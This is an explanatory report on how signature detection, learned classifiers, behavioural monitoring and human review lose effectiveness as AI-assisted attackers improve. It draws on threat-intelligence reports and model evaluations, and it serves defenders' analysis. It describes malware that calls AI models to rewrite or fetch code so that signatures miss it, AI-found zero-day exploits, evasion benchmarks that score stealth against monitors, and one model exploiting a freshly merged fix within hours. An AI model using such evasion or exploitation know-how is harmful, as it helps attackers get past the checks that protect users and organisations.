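# Why signature detection and human review degrade against more capable AI attackers

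## Detection layers and attacker capability

Companies and public bodies defend their computer networks by closing off routes that an attacker could use and by trying to recognise attacks that arrive through the routes left open. To recognise attacks, software compares files with a library of past attacks, statistical models score the files, monitoring tools track what programs do, and people review whatever remains doubtful. Security staff layer these checks, an approach called defense in depth, because a later check may catch an attack that an earlier one missed.

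Most of these checks were developed when attackers were people with fairly simple tools. AI systems now do a growing share of the attacker's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reported that AI had until then mainly sped up or scaled up existing methods of attack. By September, the security company Irregular was describing an OpenAI model that had found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Whether recognition still works against such attackers depends on the check and on which of the attacker's abilities have improved.

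### One attachment, four layers

Suppose someone emails an invoice to a clerk in a firm's accounts department, and the attached file contains hidden malware, a program secretly planted to steal data, destroy it or do other damage. The firm uses Microsoft's products, and Microsoft publishes a step-by-step description of how it filters email.

A signature scan is an early check on the file itself. It searches each new file for signatures, which are stored patterns taken from known attacks. Microsoft runs two antivirus engines here, its own and another company's. It also keeps a list of hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Once the service has identified a malicious attachment anywhere, it adds the hash to the list and blocks the same file for all its customers. This protects other customers only if the attacker sends them the same file. Antivirus software is highly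 effective against known malware but much less so against malware tailored to the target, according to the US government's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013).

If the invoice matches no signature, a learned classifier may still stop it. The classifier is a model trained on labelled harmful and harmless examples, and it scores each new file. Microsoft says its antivirus software uses small models on the clerk's own computer that classify a file within milliseconds, with specialised models for PDF files, Office macros and other formats that attackers often abuse. The software can block a suspicious file from running and send it to a larger neural network in the cloud, which analyses the full contents and returns a result within seconds. Signature scans and these classifiers are both forms of static detection, which means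 they classify a file by its contents without running it.

Behavioural detection classifies a program by what it does when it runs. Microsoft does this at two stages. Before delivery, the email service opens the attachment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the file can do no harm, and records what it does. If the invoice passes and the clerk opens it, monitoring software on the clerk's machine tracks the processes that the file starts and checks their sequence against fixed rules and additional trained models. Some behavioural tools are anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal for a user or a network and flag departures from it. The email service uses one to monitor accounts, and it raises an alert when activity in a mailbox suggests that an intruder has taken it over.

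Some alerts go to a human analyst. Human review means a person judging whether an alert, message, request or piece of code is safe, so it also includes a clerk wondering why a supplier has billed twice this month. People bring context that a score leaves out. NIST's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), a bulletin from the US standards institute, mentions network maps, trouble reports from users and a memory for common false alarms.

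### Detection, false alarms and the threshold

A layer's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are attacks, so it depends on the traffic and not on the layer. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low.

A classifier produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the alarm goes off. That threshold ties the first two rates together. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model the situation with two overlapping bell curves, one for the scores of harmless items and one for the scores of attacks. In their simulation, a single layer that flags 5% of harmless items catches 61.6% of attacks. If the two curves are equally wide, simple arithmetic gives the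 other settings of the same detector:

| False-alarm rate the defender accepts | Share of attacks the layer catches |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 75% |
| 5% | about 62% |
| 1% | about 35% |
| 0.1% | about 13% |

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real product, but every score-based detector has a table with this pattern. The choice of row depends partly on how much harm false alarms do relative to missed attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues derive a best threshold that rises as that relative harm grows and as attacks become rarer.

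The bell curves also show roughly how a more capable attacker weakens a detector. Suppose the attacker learns to make malicious files look more ordinary, halving the distance between the two curves. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the layer now catches about 25% of attacks. The defender can get back to 62% by lowering the threshold, but then about a quarter of all harmless files would trigger alarms. The same loss can therefore appear as a lower detection rate or as more false alarms, depending on where the defender sets the threshold.

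A detection rate means little without a description of the attacks used to measure it. NIST warned in 2003 that a detector's measured success depends largely on the set of attacks in the test. It also warned testers to measure the detection and false-alarm rates at the same setting, because a detector can be tuned to look good on either one alone.

### Six attacker abilities

"More capable" is too vague to test. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders earlier or better access to AI, defines a cybersecurity capability by the goal that it serves, and observes that a system good at spotting threats and a system good at exploiting flaws will help different people. Since the question here is which defenses suffer, it makes sense to divide the attacker's skills by the layer that they put under strain:

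- Producing variants: making many versions of an attack that differ in form and have the same effect. This bears most directly on signatures.
- Adapting to a detector: changing an attack in response to what a particular detector flags. Learned classifiers are the usual target.
- Finding new flaws: discovering weaknesses in software that its makers do not know about. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix for it, and an attack that uses one may resemble nothing in the defender's records.
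- Staying quiet: reaching the goal while doing little that monitoring tools would pick out.
- Working in volume: running many attacks, or many parts of one attack, at the same time. Software can often absorb this. Analysts have only so many hours.
- Persuading people: getting someone to open a file, approve a payment or give up a password. This can work without any technical flaw at all, as Souppaya and Scarfone noted of malware that relies on tricking a user into running it.

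An attacker can be strong in one of these skills and weak in another, and current AI models are. Irregular tests flaw-finding, evasion and attacks on simulated networks separately. Its evasion challenges require a model to complete a task without setting off monitoring systems, so they test staying quiet and probably adapting as well. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but on evasion Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. In a second test of finding and exploiting flaws, on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The set with the evasion tasks has only 22 challenges, so its exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, Astra was much better than Sol at breaking into software and barely better at going unnoticed, a difference that a single measure of capability would have hidden.

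The abilities can also work against each other. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) reports tests of detectors for scouting that an attacker spreads over many automated identities, each of which looks harmless on its own. One detector, which accumulates weak evidence over time, worked better when the attacker used more identities. It was ineffective against 10 or 100 identities, but caught 31.4% of cases against 1,000 and 85.7% against 10,000, with no false alarms on harmless traffic at that largest scale. This pattern was not consistent across detectors. A simpler detector of the same family did about as well against 100 identities (52.9%) as against 10,000 (57.1%), and worse in between.

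Speed helps an attacker stay unnoticed. In *Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical treatment of layered barriers, the chance of discovery at each barrier depends on how quickly defenders notice intruders and how long the barrier delays them. If a defender takes ten hours on average to notice an intruder, and the chance of discovery is constant over time, an intruder who spends ten hours on the barrier gets caught there about 63% of the time. An equally stealthy intruder who needs only one hour gets caught about 10% of the time.

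### What a layer adds

Advice to combine detection layers is common, but, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, few people say how much each layer is worth. Marginal protection is a better measure of this than detection rate, because a layer may catch only attacks that the others would have caught anyway. A layer's marginal protection is the share it stops of the attacks that get past all the other layers.

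If a firm's existing layers catch 90 out of 100 attacks, 10 succeed. The firm then adds a classifier that catches 60 of the 100, including 55 that the existing layers already caught. The classifier's detection rate is 60%, but its marginal protection is 50%, because it stops 5 of the 10 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Pendleton and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, describe a similar measure called relative detection power, which divides the same 5 by all 100 attacks. Their caution that the figures come from past attacks, while a defender buys a tool to stop future ones, applies to both measures.

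Public discussion of whether AI "breaks" a defense tends to run together three claims that this example keeps apart.

The mildest form of degradation is that the layer catches fewer attacks. Suppose attackers improve and the classifier now flags only 30 of the 100 attacks. If those 30 still include the 5 that no other layer catches, the classifier's marginal protection is unchanged, and the firm has lost very little.

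A layer can have an excellent detection rate and still add nothing to the others. If the classifier still catches 60 attacks, and all 60 are among the 90 that the other layers catch, the firm could switch it off and be no worse protected against those attacks. To find out whether a layer adds anything, the firm has to test the whole arrangement with and without it. Microsoft recommends something similar to customers who hire people to attack their systems as a test, advising them to run one exercise without human analysts and a separate one with them.

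The strongest claim is that a detection layer does harm by giving false confidence, so that a firm would stop more attacks without it. This requires the layer to weaken the rest of the system, as human review does in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation. Three automated layers raise alerts, and an analyst reviews some of them. When the analyst has time for 12% of the alerts, the system stops 97.1% of attacks and wrongly acts on 12.6% of harmless items. When the analyst reviews every alert, wrong actions fall to 0.7%, but the system stops only 88.5% of attacks. More attacks get through because the analyst mistakenly clears 10% of the real attacks under review, and everyone treats that decision as final.

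The result assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the software would have blocked every alert that nobody reviewed. Where automatic blocking is unreliable, the case for more review is stronger. Many firms would also gladly trade some detection for a twentyfold drop in false alarms. The simulation shows that a fallible reviewer with a veto can lower protection, but not how often this happens in practice.

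### Capability-sensitive and capability-robust defenses

All four layers have to distinguish an attack from something harmless, and a more capable attacker can make the two harder to tell apart. The layers are therefore capability-sensitive defenses, which become less effective as the attacker improves. For example, the signature scan on the invoice becomes less useful as the attacker gets better at producing variants.

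A capability-robust defense depends little on how able the attacker is. One example is a rule that no program files may arrive by email, which Souppaya and Scarfone list among common company policies. Microsoft's filter enforces such a rule by identifying a file's real type from its contents, regardless of its name. An attacker who gets much better at making a harmful program look harmless gains nothing against this rule, because it blocks harmless programs too.

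*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models the same contrast mathematically as an arms race between AI-assisted attackers and defenders. In the model, removing a dangerous possibility outright works against attackers of any future capability, while detection loses value and the defender must restore it each time the attacker improves. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and leave fitting the model to real data as an open problem, so the model supports the logic of the distinction but provides little evidence about the size of the effects.

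In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, an Anthropic study of one of the company's own models, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish defenses that make an attack impossible from those that only make it tedious. They expect the tedious kind to weaken considerably, because a model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly, but they expect hard barriers to remain important. Many defenses fall somewhere between the two. Even a hard barrier is usually software, and an attacker who is good at finding flaws may find one in it.

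Robust defenses, unlike detection, also deprive users of whatever they remove. The firm can do without programs sent by email, but its accounts department needs invoices, so the attachment in the example still has to go through the four layers.

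## Signatures and malware that changes its form

The signature scan on the clerk's invoice is the simplest of the four layers and the one that relies most on past malware, because nobody can write a signature for malware that hasn't been caught. Its value depends mostly on how fast new signatures arrive and how much the malware has changed in the meantime.

### How a signature comes to exist

Antivirus companies need a sample of a piece of malware before they can write a signature for it. They collect samples from their customers' machines, from decoy computers that they leave exposed, and from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have dozens of scanners check it.

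An analyst or an automated system at the company then runs the sample in a sandbox, works out which parts of the code do the damage, and compares the sample with earlier ones. Many new samples belong to a known family, a group of malicious programs that share much of their code.

Next, the company reduces the sample to a pattern. It can compute the file's hash, which takes no judgement, or pick out something distinctive inside the file, such as a stretch of code that the malware needs and ordinary software lacks. Choosing a distinctive pattern is harder. If the same pattern occurs in a popular installer, the signature will raise an alarm on every machine that has the installer, so companies test candidate patterns on large collections of harmless files.

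Finally, the company distributes the signature, either by sending it out in an update or by keeping it on a server where customers' software can look files up.

Early antivirus customers could wait weeks for an update. By 1997 IBM was preparing to pilot a system that would analyse an unknown virus and send out a remedy within minutes, and with Microsoft's shared hash list, customers no longer have to wait for an update at all. But automated systems still need a sample of the malware to analyse, so even an instant signature service can't protect the first victim.

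### What each kind of signature survives

A hash identifies one exact file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, so hashes almost never cause false alarms but are very easy to evade.

A byte pattern is a sequence of bytes in the malicious code, and it still matches if the attacker changes other parts of the file. Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal account of computer viruses, described this kind of matching and its weakness before there was an antivirus industry. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), he imagined a virus whose first line is always 1234567. A defender can stop it by refusing to run any program that begins with that line, but an attacker who knows about the check can start the virus with 123456 instead.

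A family rule combines several features that related samples share. It might require any three of five text fragments and a certain file structure. Analysts often write such rules in YARA, a language made for the purpose. A family rule will still match if the attacker changes a few of the features.

| Signature | What it describes | Changes it survives | Changes that defeat it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
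| Exact hash | One file, bit for bit | A new file name | Any change to the contents | Practically none |
| Byte pattern | One stretch of code | Changes elsewhere in the file | A change to that stretch | Few, if the stretch is distinctive |
| Family rule | A combination of shared features | New versions that keep enough of the features | A rewrite of most of the features | More, as the rule gets looser |

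FunkSec is a strain of ransomware, malware that locks up a victim's files and demands payment. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a study by the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists seven versions of FunkSec that its developer produced between January 1 and January 6, 2025. Each version has a different hash, so a defender who relied on hashes would have needed seven signatures. But all seven share a codebase, so one good family rule could have covered them.

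A broader rule can catch more variants of a piece of malware, but it also flags more harmless files, so the broadest rule isn't always the best one. Setting a classifier's threshold involves the same trade-off.

### Polymorphic and metamorphic malware

To evade scanners that look for fixed patterns, some virus writers in the late 1980s encrypted most of their code, using a different key for each copy. They left only a short decryption routine readable, so scanner makers wrote signatures for that routine.

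Polymorphic malware also varies the decryption routine, so its stored copies differ but do the same thing. Arete, a security company, dates the first examples to the early 1990s and notes that they typically changed the encryption or other disguise without adding new code or functions. Scanners can therefore run a suspicious file briefly in a simulated computer, wait until the malware has decrypted itself, and then scan the unencrypted code. A byte pattern taken from that code works on every copy.

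Metamorphic malware rewrites its whole code between copies, so there is no constant core to find after decryption. Two copies may use different instructions in a different order to reach the same result. Regswap, an early Windows example from 1998, made only modest changes, but more ambitious ones followed within a few years. *Zmist Opportunities* (Ferrie and Ször, 2001), an analysis of one such virus, recounts that the IBM researchers David Chess and Steve White demonstrated their work on undetectable viruses at an industry conference in 2000. Early the next year, a Russian virus writer known as Zombie released a magazine of his own viruses and articles, including one titled "Undetectable Virus Technology".

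Fully metamorphic viruses, which rewrite their own code, nevertheless stayed uncommon because they have to carry the software that does the rewriting. That software is difficult to write and gives scanners something else to look for. Language models could change this, because a model can rewrite a program from outside. The virus writer would then not need to build a rewriting engine, but would still have to check that each new version works.

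### Why no program can detect every virus

In work presented in 2000, Chess and White extended a result of Cohen's. Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) presented theoretical results on how far anyone can defend a system against viruses. Cohen defines a virus as a program that can alter other programs so that they contain a copy of it, possibly a changed copy, whether or not it does any other harm.

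The argument against perfect detection is short:

1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. Given any program, it always answers "virus" or "not a virus", and it is always right.
2. A programmer can then write a new program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the answer is "virus", the program does nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects other programs.
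3. If the detector answers "virus", the program never infects anything and the answer is wrong. If it answers "not a virus", the program spreads and the answer is wrong again.
4. So a perfect detector cannot exist.

Alan Turing used the same kind of reasoning in 1936 to show that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running.

Detecting viruses by their behaviour has the same limitation. Viruses use the same system services as ordinary software, and Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that turns source code into software that a computer can run. A compiler fits his definition of a virus when a programmer uses it to produce a new version of itself. It does this only on particular inputs, so a behavioural detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance, and Cohen had already shown that perfect recognition by appearance is impossible.

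Cohen also proved that no procedure can always tell whether two programs are variants of the same virus. His proof uses two programs that run the procedure on themselves, then act differently if it calls them equivalent and alike if it calls them different. This limits family rules, because no general method can sort every new file into the right family.

Cohen proved that every detector gets some virus wrong, but it may be a different virus for each detector. A defender who has captured a virus can presumably still write a detector for it. Cohen himself said that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it.

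Chess and White's *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) showed that a company with a copy of a virus that changes form cannot always build a detector that catches every form without false alarms. They treat such a virus as a set of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. The virus in their proof has a replaceable part, which can be any program. So for any detector a defender builds, one form of the virus has that detector as its replaceable part. This form runs the detector on itself, quits if the answer is "virus" and spreads otherwise, so the detector is wrong about it either way. In 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a short guide to both proofs, Juan Tapiador compares this result with Cohen's. Cohen shows that every detector fails on some virus, which may be a different virus for each detector, while Chess and White show that a single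 virus can defeat them all.

### What the proofs leave open

Both proofs rule out only a perfect detector. A detector that made one mistake in a billion files would be imperfect but still very useful. The proofs show that there is a program a detector will misclassify, but not that such programs are common or that attackers use them.

In 1984, Cohen suggested that defenders might accept flagging many harmless programs and missing some viruses in order to catch many others. He also proposed reporting events that are rare in normal use when they exceed some threshold, but noted that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. He argued that users should have different defenses, because a single virus might beat a defense that everyone shared. This is one reason to run two scanners from different companies, as Microsoft's email service does. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*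 (Evans, 2017), an essay for general readers, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that the sensible response is to redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

The proofs also apply to attackers of any skill and haven't changed since 1984, so they don't explain why a scanner would do worse against a more capable attacker. That depends on how much effort it takes to produce a version of the malware that a real, imperfect detector misclassifies, and AI could greatly reduce that effort.

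Better AI can help with recognition too. Cohen discussed a malicious compiler that recognises the login program whenever someone compiles it and secretly adds a backdoor. His countermeasure was to write a login program so unusual that the "best AI program of the day" would fail to recognise it in the time available. In that example the attacker has to recognise disguised code, but usually the defender does. A model that understands what code does should make it easier for defenders to match a rewritten malware sample to its family.

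### Signatures that arrive too late

Suppose an attacker replaces a piece of malware's code every hour, and a signature reaches customers 24 hours after the version it matches first appears. An antivirus company captures version 1 immediately, and the hash of that version reaches customers at hour 24. By then the attacker is moving on to version 25 and has not used version 1 for 23 hours. The same delay applies to every later version, so each hash arrives 23 hours after the attacker has stopped using the code it matches.

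If one part of the code stays the same in every version, a rule that describes this part will match them all. The rule also takes 24 hours to arrive, so customers have no protection on the first day. In a 30-day campaign, the rule protects them for 696 of the 720 hours, or about 97%, and the hashes protect them for none.

What matters, then, is the lifetime of the part that the signature describes, and not the lifetime of the file. If that part lasts L hours and the signature takes D hours to arrive, the signature is useful for a share (L − D)/L of the time, and for none of it if D is as large as L:

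| How long the described part lasts | Signature takes 24 hours | Signature takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0% | 83% |
| 1 day | 0% | 99% |
| 2 days | 50% | more than 99% |
| 1 week | 86% | more than 99% |
| 30 days | 97% | more than 99% |

Fast distribution can evidently make up for a lot. But the calculation is too favorable to the defender because it assumes that the company catches every version the moment it appears, which won't happen if only a few people receive it. If each victim gets a unique copy, a hash will never match anything new, however fast it is distributed. The calculation is also too favorable to the attacker in assuming that old versions are withdrawn. In practice, copies stay in mailboxes and on infected machines for months, and an old hash still finds those.

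FunkSec went through seven versions in six days, or roughly one every 21 hours, which is close to the example. With a 24-hour delay, each version's hash would have arrived after the next version was out. Unit 42 takes that pace as a sign that the developer had help from a language model. The shared codebase lasted much longer than any single version, and in that situation a rule works better than a hash.

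An attacker can also change the code only when a scanner catches it, rather than on a schedule. *Касперский нашёл вредонос?* (Antipov, 2026), from Russia, describes AI rewriting malware after Kaspersky's antivirus software detects it and then trying again. Most scanners now contain both signatures and learned classifiers, so how well AI-written variants do against them in controlled tests depends on the classifiers as much as the signatures.

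### Four malware families that use AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, has described four malware families in which AI helps hide malicious code. They are at very different stages of development.

PROMPTFLUX was the first of the four to become public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, describes a program designed to use Gemini, Google's AI model, to rewrite its own code so that signatures no longer match. Google called it experimental. Its developer had switched off some unfinished features, and it showed no ability to compromise a device or a network. One version was meant to be rewritten every hour, as in the timing example. Even then, the developer wanted each rewrite to keep certain parts of the old code, including the key that gave the program access to Gemini. A rule based on one of those parts would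 have kept working. Google also disabled the accounts and other resources connected with the malware, a useful option for a company that runs the model an attacker depends on.

Google's researchers found PROMPTFLUX by searching VirusTotal for files with code that contacts Gemini, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here*. They saw its author uploading new versions there, probably to test which scanners would catch them. The search would miss malware that uses another company's model, or malware whose author used AI only while writing it, so PROMPTFLUX may not be typical of how attackers use AI.

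HONESTCUE, which Google first observed in September 2025, gets the code for its next stage from Gemini rather than rewriting itself. That stage fetches and runs another malicious program. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 says the likely aim is to undermine both network-based detection and static analysis. A scanner can't match a pattern in code that isn't yet in the file. Google judged that one person or a small group with modest skills was behind HONESTCUE and that it was probably still a proof of concept.

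CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM are more mature and less ambitious. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 reports that suspected Russia-linked attackers have used both against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of harmless code that AI wrote to camouflage the malicious part. In CANFAIL, the AI left comments marking the blocks that had no use. This filler should hinder signatures less than it hinders people and classifiers that judge a file as a whole, because a byte pattern taken from the malicious part still matches if that part hasn't changed.

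(One sentence in the May report credits HONESTCUE with the self-rewriting. This looks like a slip, since both earlier reports and a table in the May report itself assign it to PROMPTFLUX.)

So attackers have used only the two families where AI did its work in advance, and the two that call a model while running were experiments when Google described them. Developments since May have mostly been in another direction. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers a November report in which Google is concerned about AI that finds and exploits flaws without human involvement, using tools that sacrifice stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces.

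### How much of this reaches real machines

Unit 42 tried to measure how common such malware is, which a list of four families can't show. It collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, from its own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research, and searched for them in records from Palo Alto Networks' customers. Only 12 of the 405, or 3%, had appeared on customers' computers. All 12 had raised alerts, and Unit 42 says that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer.

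Most of the other 393 were never meant for real victims. Many were demonstrations by researchers, including ransomware with a payment address from which nobody could collect money. Others were uploaded by security teams to test their own defenses, and some were ordinary malware labeled with the name of a popular AI product. Even specialists can mistake a demonstration for a real attack. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, the security firm ESET at first mistook PromptLock, AI-driven ransomware created by New York University researchers, for an active threat.

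The count is useful evidence that AI-written malware is less common than it may seem, but for several reasons it is much weaker evidence of how well defenses work against such malware.

The study's most important limitation is that Unit 42 searched only for exact hashes. If a sample had reached a customer in a slightly rewritten form, its hash would have been different and the search would have missed it, so the 3% is better read as a lower limit on the share of these programs that reached customers in some version. This limitation matters here because AI is supposed to make malware that changes its form easier to produce.

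The data are also old. The report came out in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025. They end in the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX and before it observed HONESTCUE. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the study cannot show whether attackers have used those improvements.

The sample is also small. A product that missed one in five such programs would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time. Seven of the 12 are versions of FunkSec, so the files are not really separate cases. They come from only five families, and a product that missed one family in five would catch all five about a third of the time.

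Palo Alto Networks sells detection, and the report recommends its products. That is a reason to examine what the numbers could have shown, though not a reason to think they are false. Researchers or scanners had already noticed all 405 programs in the study, so a clean record against the 12 reveals little about malware that nobody detects.

The headline of Kovacs's (2026) press report on the study, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, goes beyond the data, because Unit 42 did not compare AI-related malware with conventional malware. Public collections also contain many conventional samples that never reach a real victim. Without knowing their share, it is hard to say whether 3% is low.

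### Changed code, familiar behaviour

Unit 42 concluded that AI changed how people wrote the malware but not how it behaved when it ran. None of the samples needed a new detection method. Those that reached customers were caught by sandboxes, behavioural monitoring, checks for suspicious software certificates, and a test for unusually random contents, which suggest that a file is compressed or encrypted.

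There is good reason to expect this, because an attacker can write ransomware in many ways, but it always has to lock up files. Rewriting the code changes its appearance but not what it does. If that holds for malware generally, better AI will weaken signatures much more than behavioural detection. The finding also doesn't support relying on signatures, since Unit 42 mostly credits other methods.

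SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a more recent example of the same pattern, an intrusion on June 3, 2026, that the security company Huntress investigated. The attacker used an AI-written script to map the victim's network. Because the script was a one-off, traditional signature scanners had nothing to match it against. The rest of the intrusion was conventional. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials, put the tools in a commonly used folder and took the data out through legitimate cloud software. SC Media concludes that defenders should look for malicious actions and rely less on known signatures.

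For malware on real machines, however, this conclusion covers only cases where AI had finished its part before the program ran, because Unit 42 describes none of the 12 programs as consulting an AI model while running. Google's May report also describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android app whose behaviour does depend on AI: it sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and receives back the next action to take. The app still has to tap, swipe and contact a server, and monitoring tools can watch for all of these. But the sequence may differ from one phone to the next, so rules that expect a fixed sequence could miss it, just as signatures can miss malware whose code changes.

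## Attacks without an earlier example

A family rule like the one that could have covered FunkSec's seven versions works only if defenders have caught an earlier version. When an attacker uses a flaw that nobody has reported, signature writers have no sample to work from, so getting signatures to customers faster doesn't help.

### From variation to novelty

Defenders can detect a variation on a known attack with a better pattern, because the variation keeps something they have already seen. This doesn't work for a new kind of attack, which has no familiar feature to match. Most real attacks fall between the two.

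Repackaged malware is close to pure variation, because defenders hold samples of its relatives.

An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a flaw in software. When an exploit for a published flaw is new, defenders have no sample of it, but the software's maker has announced the flaw and released a fix. Defenders can study the announcement and the fix and write a rule that matches attempts to use the flaw, perhaps before the first attack. Security researchers call such a flaw an n-day, because it has been public for some number of days.

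A zero-day is the attack least like anything in the defender's records, because defenders have neither a sample of the exploit nor a description of the flaw. They can't write a signature until someone notices an attack by other means.

### A zero-day exploit written with AI

In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planning a mass attack had a script that bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks its discovery may have stopped the attack before it began. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the maker has since issued a fix and that the criminals' own errors probably also hindered the attack.

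Google is highly confident that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was one of its own. Much of the evidence is the style of the script, which had textbook formatting, many teaching comments and an invented severity score. This style is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for a script.

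The type of flaw gives Google's view some further support. It was a logic error in software that appeared to work correctly. Conventional testing tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss such errors. Google argues that language models are good at finding them because the models can compare what a programmer seems to have intended with what the code does.

This may not have been the first such exploit. Google recognised it partly from traces that a more careful author would have removed, so earlier ones could easily have gone unnoticed.

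The May report also has evidence of attackers using AI on published flaws. Google saw APT45, a North Korean hacking group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that exploits for them worked. Google judged that the group could not practically have managed a collection of exploits on that scale without AI.

### Counting zero-days

Google also counts the zero-days that attackers use. Its total for 2025 was 90, or about 8 a month, after 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). There were 22 in August 2026 alone, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on September 30, 2026. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, cites the August figure alongside the findings of the group's November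 threat report.

August 2026 was unusual, with 22 zero-days. The average for January to August was 11 a month, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), so the other seven months averaged between 9 and 10, slightly more than in 2025. One month can't show whether August's jump was the start of a lasting rise.

Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, calls the rise from 8 to 11 marginal. That seems too mild for an increase of more than a third. At 11 a month, the total for a full year would be 132, well above the 2023 record.

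Published flaws account for at least as much of the growth as zero-days do. Woollacott reports that attackers exploited a total of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026. If those totals include zero-days, the number of already-published flaws exploited rose from roughly 3 a month to roughly 7. In *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, Greig (2026) quotes Google's view that attackers are quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The averages only partly support this, since zero-days were still more than half of all exploited flaws.

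It is harder to say how much of the change is due to attackers using AI. Google calls it "possible" that they find it easier to have AI analyse fixes and announcements than to look for new flaws. But the number of published flaws also more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and defenders' own AI tools found some of them. For example, an AI research agent called Hacktron discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups were within seven. Attackers would therefore have had more flaws to choose from even if they hadn't used AI. Still, only about one in 431 of the flaws published this year has turned up in a known attack.

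### What models can do against real products

Attack counts depend on what criminals and governments choose to do, whereas FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software and hardware, measures what a model can do when given the task. Irregular gives the model a current, off-the-shelf product with its normal defenses and a verifiable objective, such as running a command that the product should not allow. Irregular doesn't plant a flaw, lay out a route, or tell the model where to look. Every attempt at a challenge starts from the same configuration.

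GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. One solution used a zero-day in a widely used database system that let someone with a read-only account take over the server software. Irregular estimates that finding and exploiting this flaw would typically take an experienced specialist several days. The older GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws in the evaluation.

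FrontierCyber is also the test on which GPT-6 Astra later solved 86 of 226 challenges to Sol's 34, which makes Astra about 2.5 times as successful. Setting Astra's result against Sol's earlier 19 of 197 would suggest a factor of 4, but the challenges were not the same. Irregular also breaks the results down by how difficult it predicted each challenge would be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
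|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what a model finds difficult. It is therefore unclear whether the zero on Elite challenges reflects a real limit or whether the next model might solve several of them.

Not all 86 successes involved a zero-day, because some challenges can be solved with a known flaw. Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed, and at the same compute prices, its successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's. But it had no success against fully hardened targets. In one case it broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

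### Five hours and four days

One of Sol's successes involved a flaw somewhere between a zero-day and a published flaw. Open-source programmers often add a fix to their shared code before they release a version that contains it. Until the release, anyone can read the fix, but ordinary users can't install it in the normal way. Irregular calls a flaw at this stage an ε-day flaw, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

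Sol's task was to run code outside a sandbox. It looked through the public source code of the sandboxed software and noticed a fix that the programmers had merged into the main code 55 minutes before the test began. Sol recognised that the fix might close a security hole still open in the version it was attacking. It had a working exploit five hours after the merge. The programmers released the fixed version four days later.

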